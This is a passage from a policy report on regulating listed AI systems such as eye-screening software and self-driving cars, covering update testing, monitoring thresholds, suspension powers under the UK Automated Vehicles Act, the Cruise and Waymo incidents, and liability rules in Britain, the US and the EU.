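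The new model found 20 patients whom the old one had missed, but missed 12 whom the old one had found. If most of those 12 are over 80, the update has made the system better on average but worse for that age group. The plan therefore needs a limit for each important group as well as the overall one.

An accuracy test is not enough for pregnant patients, because diabetic eye disease can progress faster during pregnancy. RetinaSort's advice to come back in 12 months could be dangerous even if it read every photograph correctly. The FDA's guidance allows some plans to cover a particular group within a device's approved population, but RetinaSort's entry excludes pregnant patients altogether.

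### Small changes that add up

If a plan compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a loss of two percentage points each time, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 80% without breaking any rule. The FDA therefore also wants a comparison with the original device. This comparison can detect only changes that the tests measure, so a regulator should also review the whole system periodically.

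Repeated attempts are a risk here, as they were with Legion Health's pass marks. A model that is exactly two points worse than the original has about a 2.5% chance of passing RetinaSort's sensitivity test by luck. If the company tried ten such models, each on a different set of patients, the chance that at least one would pass is about 22%. A plan should limit the number of attempts and require new test patients before developers learn what works on the old ones.

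Some developers now use a second AI model to judge the answers from different versions of a system and pick the best update. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance sets no accuracy threshold for these judges, and proposes that developers arrange an independent clinical evaluation of any update chosen this way. This is sensible, because a judge that makes the same mistakes as the system would mark them correct.

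### Safety fixes that wait for review

Slow review can keep software with a known fault in use. Innolitics found that a traditional 510(k) took a median of 170.5 days in the second quarter of 2026, while a special 510(k), which covers some changes to a maker's own device, took 29. If a fault made screening software miss one extra patient in every 1,000, and clinics used it on 500 patients a day, a 170-day wait would mean about 85 more missed patients, and a 29-day wait about 15.

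A regulator could let a company release an urgent fix at once and submit the evidence within days. The FDA already lets medical device makers release most changes that only strengthen cybersecurity without seeking a new clearance. But a hurried fix can do more damage than the fault it is meant to correct. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals. Releasing a fix to a few clinics first and keeping the old version ready to restore would limit the harm from such a mistake.

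Some owners won't install a fix, which may reduce what their insurer has to pay but doesn't protect the people around them. The register entry should list the older versions that are still approved and when their approval ends.

### When a supplier changes the model

A listed product may depend on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that another company trains and often runs on its own servers. If the supplier changes that model, the product can behave differently even though the responsible entity has changed nothing.

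The FDA has little experience of this problem. As of June 2026, it did not appear to have authorised any device that used generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August it published a discussion paper on such devices. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes the paper as a request for feedback rather than draft guidance. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the paper lists limited visibility into other companies' foundation models as a risk. One of the paper's 26 questions is about updates to those models, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*.

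The FDA suggested that suppliers could voluntarily give it confidential files on how they trained their models, the models' limits and their performance in healthcare tests. Device makers could then refer to these files in their own applications, HLTH (2026) reports. A file would not authorise the model for use in any device, and the device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The files could avoid a lot of duplicated paperwork, but a device maker would not learn from a confidential file at the FDA that its supplier had changed something.

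A register could make the responsible entity answer for its supplier's changes as if they were its own. The entity would have to use a fixed version of the model, name that version in its entry, and have a contract that guarantees notice before the supplier alters or retires it. The notice period has to be long enough for testing. If the supplier gives 60 days' notice and a new approval takes 170 days, the entity will have to take its product out of use from the day of the change until the approval is granted. A change plan would help only if it covered the replacement in detail. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that an FDA change plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement".

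The company should also check for unannounced changes. It could run the same 500 stored cases through the live system every night and compare the answers. If a supplier's update altered 1% of results, the company would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one difference on the first night. If the update altered only 0.1%, the chance would be 39%, and rerunning the same cases the next night would not help much. Generative models can give different answers to the same question, so the company would first have to measure how much its results vary when nothing has changed.

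## Monitoring, suspending and removing listed systems

After listing a system, the regulator needs ways to notice if it becomes less safe, whatever the cause, and the power to stop it.

### What the regulator needs to see

Incident reports are hard to interpret without exposure figures, such as miles driven or patients screened. Ten crashes in a month would be alarming for a fleet that drove 100,000 miles but unremarkable for one that drove ten million. Exposure figures also help a regulator judge whether there are incidents it hasn't heard about. In October 2025, after a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus, NHTSA noted that the company's cars were driving about two million miles a week and concluded that similar incidents had likely happened before.

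NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, which settled a case against the robotaxi company Cruise, is a good model for regular reporting. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report how many vehicles it ran in each postal area, how far they drove, and whether a safety driver was on board. It also had to describe important software updates and known traffic violations, including those that never led to a ticket. The last report covered the company's own safety measures, including which results would allow it to expand and which would make it cut back. The order applied only to Cruise, for two years, after the company had misled the agency. A register could require the same reporting from every responsible entity from the first day.

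Outsiders bring some problems to light by complaining, as firefighters in San Francisco did when they recorded driverless cars getting in their way. Section 40 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the minister require police forces and local authorities to report incidents. To audit a company, the minister can demand documents, require it to make staff available for interview, and apply for a warrant to search its premises.

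Section 38 adds a duty to monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles, check it against the safety principles, and publish a report every year. Section 39 requires arrangements for identifying and investigating individual incidents. As of February 2025, the government still had to develop both the scheme for regulating vehicles in use and an independent team of investigators, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*.

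### Setting an alarm threshold

Suppose a listed fleet of delivery vehicles normally has four minor collisions a month, which the regulator accepts. A bad update could double that to eight. Because the number varies by chance, the regulator has to choose a monthly count at which it will investigate. The table treats each collision as an independent event.

| Investigate at | False alarms while the true rate is still four | Chance of missing a doubled rate in a given month |
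| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 or more | 21% of months, or about five every two years | 19% |
| 8 or more | 5% of months, or about one every 20 months | 45% |
| 10 or more | 0.8% of months, or about one every ten years | 72% |

Counting over three months makes the choice easier. An alarm at 18 collisions a quarter would go off wrongly in 6% of quarters and miss a doubled rate in 9%. But a fault could continue for three months before anyone looked into it. A regulator could use both counts, with a low monthly threshold that leads only to a request for data and a stricter quarterly threshold for suspension.

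These figures hold only if the fleet's mileage stays the same. If the fleet doubles, eight collisions a month is normal. A threshold is also unsuitable for the worst events, since a single death should always lead to an investigation.

### The British powers, step by step

Section 8 of the 2024 Act lets the minister vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the responsible entity agrees. The government's *Explanatory Notes* (2024) to the Act expect this to be the usual course. Without agreement, the minister needs one of three grounds:

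- The vehicle does not meet an authorisation requirement, or has failed to meet one in the past.
- The vehicle has committed a traffic infraction.
- The vehicle no longer passes the self-driving test in all the places and circumstances that the authorisation covers.

The second ground is so broad that, read literally, a whole model could lose its authorisation because one car strayed into a bus lane. The minister can instead use milder measures for a first offence. A compliance notice sets out what the company must do to prevent a repeat, a redress notice can require it to compensate other road users, and a monetary penalty can be based on its turnover.

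If the minister suspects that one of the three grounds exists and plans to investigate, he or she can also suspend or temporarily vary the authorisation in the meantime. The suspension or variation must end when the investigation does, unless more time is needed to take further action.

Under Schedule 1, the minister normally tells the company what he or she intends to do and why, considers its reply, and then gives reasons for the final decision. If a suspension is too urgent for that, the minister can impose it at once and hear from the company afterwards. The *Explanatory Notes* suggest that urgent withdrawal is possible too, but the schedule allows the urgent procedure only for suspension and temporary variation. This limit is sensible because a suspension already takes the vehicle out of self-driving use.

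The company can appeal to a tribunal. It can argue that the failure or infraction never happened, that the minister relied on a factual mistake about the self-driving test, that the decision was unreasonable, or that the minister broke the rules of procedure. If the tribunal agrees on any of these points, it must order the minister to undo the measure or to reconsider it by a set date. A company suspended on suspicion alone can argue only unreasonableness or a procedural error. Nothing in the schedule pauses a suspension while the appeal is heard.

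The minister can lift a suspension at any time, but the Act provides for restoring a withdrawn authorisation only after a tribunal directs it. Without a successful appeal, a company would presumably have to submit a new application. If the responsible entity no longer exists, the minister can suspend or withdraw the authorisation by publishing a notice, since there may be nobody to notify.

Owners also need to know when an authorisation changes. Section 9 obliges the minister to set requirements that make people less likely to unknowingly use a vehicle in a way that is no longer authorised. The *Explanatory Notes* give the example of switching the feature off remotely. The owner could still drive a car that has ordinary controls, but would again be responsible for the driving.

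### The gap between the notice and the register

An authorisation takes effect when it is entered in the register, but a suspension normally takes effect when the company receives notice of it, before officials have updated the register. Under section 41, a notice counts as received as soon as someone acting for the company could have viewed it, even if no one did.

Suppose the minister emails a suspension notice at 6 pm on a Friday and officials correct the register at 9 am on Monday. For 63 hours, the register would show an approval that no longer applied. An owner who checked it on Saturday would conclude that she could read while her car drove on the motorway, and a police officer who stopped her and checked the register would conclude the same.

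Better administration could close most of this gap without a change in the law. A notice can specify a later starting time, so in less urgent cases officials could schedule the register to change at that time. In urgent cases, they could publish the correction as they send the notice.

However, most owners won't check a web page before each journey. A machine-readable entry would list, in a fixed format, the system's status, when that status took effect, the approved features and places, and the permitted software versions. A car could check this entry before making self-driving available. Insurers and police forces could connect to the same source, so corrections would reach all of them at the same time.

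Live checks don't work where there is no mobile signal. If cars need a connection to drive themselves, a network failure stops the whole fleet from doing so, but if they don't, a suspended car in a remote valley keeps driving itself. One compromise is to let each check remain valid for 12 hours and have the company send a separate command for dangerous faults. Cars already moving would need time to hand over to the driver or stop somewhere safe. The system would also need strong security, because anyone who could forge a suspension could stop every car of that type.

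### Cruise, October 2023

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over before stopping. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph before it stopped again.

Three regulators heard from Cruise the next day. None of them heard from its staff that the car had dragged her.

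| Regulator | What Cruise told or showed it on 3 October | When it received the full video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NHTSA | A spoken summary and a written report that left out the dragging | 3 October |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A video that ended when the car first stopped | 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | A telephone account that left out the dragging | 19 October |

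According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, Cruise staff had tried to show NHTSA the whole video during a call that morning, but technical problems kept the crucial part from playing. They sent NHTSA a copy later that day. But the written report left out the dragging, as did a second report on 11 October, and Cruise did not correct the record until 3 November. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and had to ask for the rest of the footage. CPUC staff got it only by making a formal data request, which Cruise took two weeks to answer.

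California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) followed on 24 October, 22 days after the crash and 11 days after the department received the full video. It gave two reasons: the car's second movement suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information by leaving that movement out. Cruise could ask for a hearing within five days, but a request would not delay the suspension. The first reason could have justified a suspension even if Cruise had disclosed everything, though the department might then have acted much sooner.

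The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for public service and driverless testing, but let the company keep testing with safety drivers. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date and made reinstatement depend on Cruise meeting the department's requirements. Cruise then stopped its driverless operations across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, Newsday reported.

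Cruise's fines totaled about $2.1 million, which was small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into the business. The CPUC imposed its maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of 15 days on which Cruise withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). A settlement with NHTSA cost the company $1.5 million. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors could revive the charge if the company broke the agreement within three years.

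Losing the permits did Cruise far more damage. According to NBC Bay Area, the CPUC said in June 2024 that Cruise's passenger permit would stay suspended and gave no date for reinstating it. Cruise never resumed its driverless passenger service, and General Motors stopped funding it that December.

All three regulators depended on Cruise for the footage. A register could require responsible entities to send every regulator involved the complete sensor record of any serious crash within 24 hours, rather than a summary by the company's staff. British ministers will be able to suspend an authorisation on suspicion alone, but they will still need information that raises that suspicion.

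### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars kept their approval while the company corrected a dangerous fault that could make them drive on after stopping for a school bus. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted what other vehicles would do. The software could then classify a stopped car as blocking the bus and move it out of the way.

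Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, through its own monitoring. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It decided on 2 December to issue a recall and filed the report eight days later. The recall therefore did not change the vehicles, but it put the fault on the public record, along with 12 related citations and the fact that nobody had been hit. *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) quotes Waymo as believing that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance", which is a weaker claim than saying they had solved the problem.

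The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 cases in which Waymo cars passed its buses, five of them after the company said it had updated the software, according to The Robot Report. More cases followed in 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes one on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

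The November fix could not have prevented that mistake, because a person made it. A regulator that checked only the new software would have missed the problem, which is a good reason to include remote staff in any review of a correction. Talk 1370 reported that the board later added an incident from 25 March to its investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

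On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026), Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to notice the violation, and schools are closed for much of the summer.

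Removing the whole fleet would have been hard to justify, given Waymo's good overall crash record. Human drivers broke the same law, and five of them passed the bus in the January incident. A regulator could instead have kept Waymo's cars off school bus routes at the start and end of the school day until several weeks had passed without a violation.

Waymo has accepted similar limits for other faults. According to NHTSA, it found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, and by 20 April 2026 it had tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix. It also restricted freeway driving when its cars were at risk of entering closed construction zones on freeways. In Britain, the minister could impose such limits by varying the authorisation, and the register should show them.

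### Medical devices and drones

Makers start most recalls of medical devices in the United States. A recall can mean correcting a device where it is, such as by updating its software in a clinic. A maker that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk generally has to tell the FDA within ten working days. The agency classifies recalls by how dangerous the fault is. If a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order the maker to stop distributing it and to tell clinicians to stop using it. After offering a hearing, the agency can turn that order into a compulsory recall.

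A recall does not cancel a device's clearance, and cancelling a clearance can be hard. The FDA cleared a knee implant called Menaflex in 2008, but later decided that this had been a mistake and rescinded the clearance. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled in *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell* that the agency should have used the slower process of reclassifying the device. A law that creates a register should therefore state plainly how the regulator can remove an entry, including one made by mistake.

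Aviation authorities usually act against the drone operator, because the permission names the operator. The FAA can cancel a waiver, and Britain's Civil Aviation Authority can provisionally suspend a permission while it investigates. This works well if one company has skipped maintenance or trained its crews badly. If the drone's design is at fault, other companies may keep flying the same model until the authority acts against them too.

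Authorities can ground a whole type of crewed aircraft, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX after its second crash. The FAA did not let it fly again for 20 months. The British vehicle scheme will let the minister suspend a vehicle's authorisation or, under the planned licensing rules, an operator's licence.

### When removal does harm

Suspending a system protects people only if they have something safer to use instead. Suppose RetinaSort, the invented eye-screening system, checks 2,000 patients a week, of whom 200 have the disease. It normally detects 180 of them, but a fault reduces that to 160. If the regulator suspends the system and specialists can examine only 500 patients a week, about 50 of those patients will have the disease. Even if the specialists find every case, the clinics will detect about 110 fewer cases a week than with the faulty software.

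This comparison overstates the harm of suspension. Patients whom RetinaSort wrongly clears are reassured for 12 months, whereas clinics can call back waiting patients as soon as the system is back in use. A two-week suspension would probably do less harm than the fault, but a six-month one might do more. It may be better to keep the software running and have the specialists recheck 500 of its all-clear results each week, starting with the patients at highest risk. RetinaSort would then be partly supervised, and its register entry would have to show this.

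People can also lose the skills they need to take over. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall, but a regulator should not assume that staff will perform as well as they did before the system was introduced.

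Stopping vehicles suddenly has its own dangers. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out, and Waymo cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. A remote command that halted thousands of cars at once could block traffic across a city and trap ambulances.

A regulator should ask for a fallback plan before it lists a system. The plan should state who will take over, how quickly they can start and how many cases they can handle. For a prescription service, it might guarantee that a physician reviews each waiting request before the patient's medicine runs out. For software, the simplest fallback is often the last approved version, unless it has the same fault.

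The company should test the plan, for example by switching the system off in a few clinics for a day each year. It should also revise the plan as the system spreads, because ten specialists can cover for 20 clinics but not for 2,000. A competing product may be a poor substitute if it runs on the same foundation model, since one fault could force the regulator to suspend both.

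## Settling who is liable when a listed system causes harm

Some injuries will happen despite good monitoring and a tested fallback plan, and the law has to settle who pays for them. In Britain, the insurer of a listed car must compensate victims directly, and the 2024 Act will protect the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the way the car drives. In the United States, some kinds of approval give the maker a defence when an injured person sues. A government can adopt any of these rules without the others.

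### Making the insurer pay

Someone injured by an ordinary car in Britain usually has to show that its driver was careless, and the driver's insurer then pays. This arrangement works badly for a self-driving car, because the person inside may have done nothing wrong. The victim would have to sue the maker and prove that its software was at fault, which could take years and cost more than the claim was worth.

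Part 1 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* requires a listed car's insurer to compensate anyone who suffers injury or damage in an accident the car causes while driving itself. The victim has to show that the car was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless.

The rule also helps the person in the driver's seat. Compulsory motor insurance covers the harm drivers do to other people, not their own injuries. Under the Act, a user who was reading when the car left the road can claim from the car's insurer. The insurer does not have to pay for damage to the car itself or to the user's own belongings, and its liability for other property is currently capped at £1.2 million per accident. Some public bodies do not have to insure their vehicles and must pay victims themselves.

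Victims who are partly to blame receive less compensation. If a cyclist's injuries are worth £100,000 and a court finds that riding without lights made her 25% responsible, she gets £75,000. Software cannot be negligent, so the court treats the car's behaviour as the insurer's fault when it calculates the reduction. The person in charge of the car gets nothing if the accident was wholly due to their own negligence in letting it start driving itself at the wrong time, for example in thick fog.

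An insurer can limit its liability in only two situations. In the first, the insured person altered the software in a way the policy forbids, or knew that someone else had. In the second, they failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was safety-critical, meaning the car was unsafe without it. These limits apply only to the insured person's own injuries. If an owner ignores such an update and the car hits a pedestrian, the insurer still pays the pedestrian but can then recover the money from the owner as far as the policy allows.

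Once it has settled a claim, the insurer can recover its costs from anyone else who was legally liable to the victim, such as the car maker. But it has to prove what the victim would have had to prove, either negligence or a defective product. It is unclear whether downloaded software counts as a product under the main British statute on defective products, which dates from 1987. If insurers cannot recover from makers, motorists will pay through their premiums, and makers will have less reason to prevent crashes. Insurers are at least better placed than individual victims to bring these cases, because they see many similar crashes and can afford experts.

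The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* keeps this scheme but will apply it to authorised vehicles instead of listed ones. It also replaces the 2018 test of "driving itself", which depends on whether the car needs monitoring. Under the new test, a car will be driving itself if it is travelling with an authorised feature engaged, which the car's records should show. The new definition does not mention the places where the feature is authorised for use, so the insurer would apparently still have to pay if a car used its motorway feature in a village.

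Another amendment replaces the requirement that the vehicle was insured with a requirement that an insured person was using it. Someone hit by a stolen car might therefore have to claim elsewhere, for example from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured drivers. None of these amendments is in force yet.

### Protecting the user from prosecution

Sections 46 to 48 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deal with criminal liability, which insurance does not settle. They protect the "user-in-charge", the person seated where they could take control while an authorised feature drives. If the car speeds or drives carelessly, the user-in-charge does not commit the offence. The protection can continue after the user takes over. If the car enters a bend too fast and then hands back control, the user is not guilty of an offence that results from the car's speed, unless their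 own driving also falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

The law still treats the user-in-charge as the driver for other purposes, so being drunk in the driver's seat remains an offence. The user also loses the protection in four situations:

- The car has asked them to take over and the time allowed has run out. They keep the protection if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with a user who does not respond.
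- They choose to get out and leave the car parked or stopped illegally.
- The car uses a road without paying a toll or charge.
- They have tampered with the car so that the feature works outside its authorised places or circumstances, or they know that someone else has.

A user who relies on this protection in court must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the time for taking over had not run out. The evidence will usually be in the car's records, which the company may hold. A regulator should therefore make it a condition of listing that companies give users these records promptly and free of charge.

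The company responsible for the car, not the user, faces regulatory penalties. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the minister's redress notices can cover even "inconvenience" or "annoyance" caused by the company's breach of its duties. Drivers stuck behind a row of stalled robotaxis might therefore get redress, even though they would have no injury to claim for.

Users lose their protection as soon as a suspension of the authorisation takes effect. Section 51 makes an exception for people who could not reasonably be expected to know about the suspension. An owner who relied on a register that officials had not yet corrected would probably qualify, but one who ignored a warning on the dashboard would not.

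### Reserving the word "self-driving"

Drivers can rely on these rules only if they know which cars qualify. From 7 January 2027, marketing restrictions reserve eight terms for those cars. Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026) lists them as "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". Simmons & Simmons explain that a maker can still advertise "autonomous emergency braking", because the word describes one feature rather than the whole car.

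A separate offence covers any promotion likely to confuse users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can safely drive itself, whatever its wording. Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles* (2026) reports that the government left "robotaxi" and "AI driver" to be covered by this broader offence. Each offence carries up to two years in prison, an unlimited fine or both. Directors can be personally guilty if they agreed to the offence or caused it by neglect. The same promotion could also break consumer law, which lets the Competition and Markets Authority fine a business up to 10% of its global turnover without going to court.

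The government's 2025 consultation, *Automated vehicles*, gives examples of how the rules would work. A "self-drive van for hire" is probably lawful, because customers understand that they have to drive it. A maker that offers car owners a trial of unauthorised "self-driving software" commits an offence. A newspaper that prints a misleading advertisement has a defence if it had no reason to suspect a problem, but not if it keeps running the advertisement after the regulator warns it.

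A suspended vehicle no longer counts as authorised under the marketing rules, so a car dealer whose website still called it "self-driving" on the evening of the suspension would apparently commit an offence. Businesses that took all reasonable precautions have a defence to the confusion offence, but a British dealer advertising to British customers has no such defence to the offence covering the eight terms. Prosecutors would probably not pursue a dealer over an honest delay of a few hours, though the law would be fairer if it gave dealers a day to correct their advertisements.

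A system's name can also affect civil claims. In August 2025 a jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver was using Autopilot, which requires constant supervision. The victims' lawyers had argued that Tesla's marketing encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

### One crash under three statuses

Suppose a car drives into a stationary van on a motorway while its owner is reading, and the van driver has an injury claim worth £200,000. Suppose also that the 2024 Act is fully in force, the owner is insured, and the van driver did nothing wrong. In the last column of the table, the minister suspended the authorisation an hour before the crash and the owner had no way of knowing.

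| Question | Car is authorised | Car was never authorised | Authorisation suspended an hour earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How does the van driver get paid? | The owner's insurer pays, without proof of fault | The owner's insurer pays once the van driver shows that the owner was careless, which is easy because she was reading | The owner's insurer apparently still pays without proof of fault |
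| Can the owner claim for her own injuries? | Yes, from the insurer | Only by suing someone else, such as the maker, and a court would reduce her damages because she was reading | Apparently yes, from the insurer |
| Can prosecutors charge the owner over the driving? | No | Yes, with careless or dangerous driving | No, because she could not reasonably have known |
| What does the maker face? | A claim from the insurer, and regulatory penalties | Possible claims for a defective product, and prosecution if it advertised the car as self-driving | The same as for an authorised car, plus questions about why the feature still worked |

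The van driver receives compensation in every case, so the car's status matters most to the owner. The answers about insurance in the last column depend on section 9 of the 2024 Act. Under that section, suspension ends a vehicle's authorised status for a few purposes, including the user's protection and the marketing rules, but "does not otherwise affect the authorisation". A suspended vehicle therefore seems to remain authorised for insurance purposes, although no court has considered this.

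If the minister had withdrawn the authorisation instead, the van driver could be worse off. The car would no longer be an authorised vehicle, so the special insurance rule would apparently not apply. The owner would still be protected from prosecution because she did not know about the withdrawal, and for the same reason a court might find that she had not been careless. The van driver might then have to prove a case against the maker, which is what the 2018 Act was meant to avoid. Parliament could fix this by keeping the insurer liable whenever the user is still protected under section 51.

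### When American approval blocks a lawsuit

The United States has no equivalent insurance rule for medical devices, so an injured patient normally sues under state law. But the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 forbid states to impose device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. According to UCLA Law, Congress was responding to a wave of lawsuits and new state regulations. This ban, which lawyers call pre-emption, can block lawsuits as well as regulations, because a state that makes a company pay damages for an unsafe design is in effect requiring a safer one.

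In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a woman to sue Medtronic after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor blamed the lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The FDA had cleared the lead through the 510(k) route as substantially equivalent to older devices, but had told Medtronic that clearance was not an endorsement of the lead's safety. At the time, the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 on a premarket approval.

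In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result. A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it to 10 atmospheres, above the label's limit of eight. The FDA had given the device premarket approval, so Medtronic had to make it almost exactly as approved. The Court held that this approval imposed federal requirements specific to the device and that New York's rules on negligence and defective products would have added to them, so the family's claims failed.

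Premarket approval blocks some claims, but a patient can generally still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements and state law also makes the maker liable for doing so. Reed Smith's *The Narrow Gap Is Not Wide Enough for Wieder* describes a March 2026 ruling about a child's cochlear implant that allegedly failed when fluid got inside. The court dismissed the claims about defects and warnings, mostly because of pre-emption, but let three negligence claims continue.

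*Riegel* gives makers of AI devices little protection from lawsuits, because nearly all their products took the 510(k) route. Under *Lohr*, the FDA's finding that a new device is equivalent to an older one does not by itself block a lawsuit over the new device's safety. It is reasonable for these makers to remain open to such lawsuits, since they usually have to supply less evidence before they can sell.

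The position is less clear for devices authorized through the De Novo route, such as IDx-DR. Makers argue that the special controls the FDA sets for these devices count as specific federal requirements. Tauber (2024) reports that a federal court in Louisiana accepted this kind of argument in *Dickson v. Dexcom*. But Freeman Mathis & Gary's *A De Novo Look at the FDA's De Novo Classification Process* reports that another federal court rejected it in *Desch v. Merz* because the controls were not specific enough to the device.

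IDx-DR's controls set no minimum accuracy, so its maker would have a better argument against a claim that the label needed another warning than against a claim that the software missed too many cases. The Supreme Court may have strengthened makers' arguments in *Durnell*, a pesticide case about almost identical wording. Reed Smith's *DiToto Is a Total Mess* argues that, under the ruling, courts cannot start from a presumption against pre-emption. Reed Smith defends manufacturers, and even if its reading is right, a court would still have to find a federal requirement that the lawsuit would add to.

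### The new European rules

European law gives manufacturers much less protection. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes them liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence*, so older products remain under the previous rules.

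The reformed EU Product Liability Directive counts software as a product. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists software built into other products, stand-alone software, online services and AI systems among the products covered. The law treats an AI developer as a manufacturer, according to *EU* (DataGuidance, 2024).

An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. According to a European Parliament summary, they can ask a court to make the manufacturer disclose evidence. The summary also says the court will presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely. This could help someone injured by a driving model whose decisions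 its maker cannot explain.

Official approval does not by itself protect a manufacturer from liability. The related defence covers only defects that resulted from obeying a legal requirement. For example, if the law prescribed a particular warning sound and that sound confused drivers, the manufacturer could use the defence. A manufacturer whose car failed to recognise a pedestrian could not, because vehicle approval doesn't prescribe how software should recognise one.

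The manufacturer also remains liable for defects in updates under its control, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety. A pre-approved change plan would therefore not protect it from liability for a defective retrained model. Courts must consider recalls and other interventions by regulators, so a suspension on a register could help an injured person's case without proving it.

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses. If an automated system wrongly refused someone a loan, that person would have to rely on other laws.

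### Wrong diagnoses and prescriptions

A physician who is only advised by software is usually liable for the final decision, but when the software diagnoses alone, no physician has made a decision that could be careless. The American Medical Association has argued since 2019 that developers of autonomous AI are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and should accept it by carrying suitable insurance and in their contracts with users. The association represents physicians, who benefit from this position, but its reasoning is sound because a clinic cannot inspect or correct the software. The maker of IDx-DR has said it accepts liability for the software's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance.

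A clinic should still be responsible for its own mistakes. If staff used RetinaSort, the invented eye-screening system, with a camera that its register entry did not cover, the company could fairly blame the clinic for a missed case. The entry would help a court decide because it lists each party's tasks and the conditions that apply.

Liability is harder to settle when everyone has followed the rules. RetinaSort misses one in ten patients with the disease even when it works as the regulator expected. A patient it misses may struggle to show that the company was negligent or the product defective, and could lose their sight without compensation.

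Paying all such patients without proof of fault would be expensive. Suppose the system screens 100,000 people a year, of whom 10,000 have the disease, and misses 1,000. If 2% of those missed lose sight that earlier treatment would have saved, and each receives £200,000, the total is £4 million, or £40 for every person screened. At that price, some clinics might stop screening, and more patients would go blind. The case for paying without proof of fault is stronger for cars, because a car that hits someone causes an injury that would not otherwise have happened, while many of RetinaSort's patients would otherwise have had no eye examination. A better rule for screening software might be to compensate patients automatically when the system was performing below its listed accuracy or the company broke a condition of its entry.

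Utah's agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions, relaxes some state rules but leaves patients' legal remedies in place, so a patient harmed by a wrong renewal can sue. The agreement also makes clear that the state does not endorse the product, so Doctronic cannot present the agreement as proof that its AI is safe. The company says it holds malpractice insurance covering the AI.

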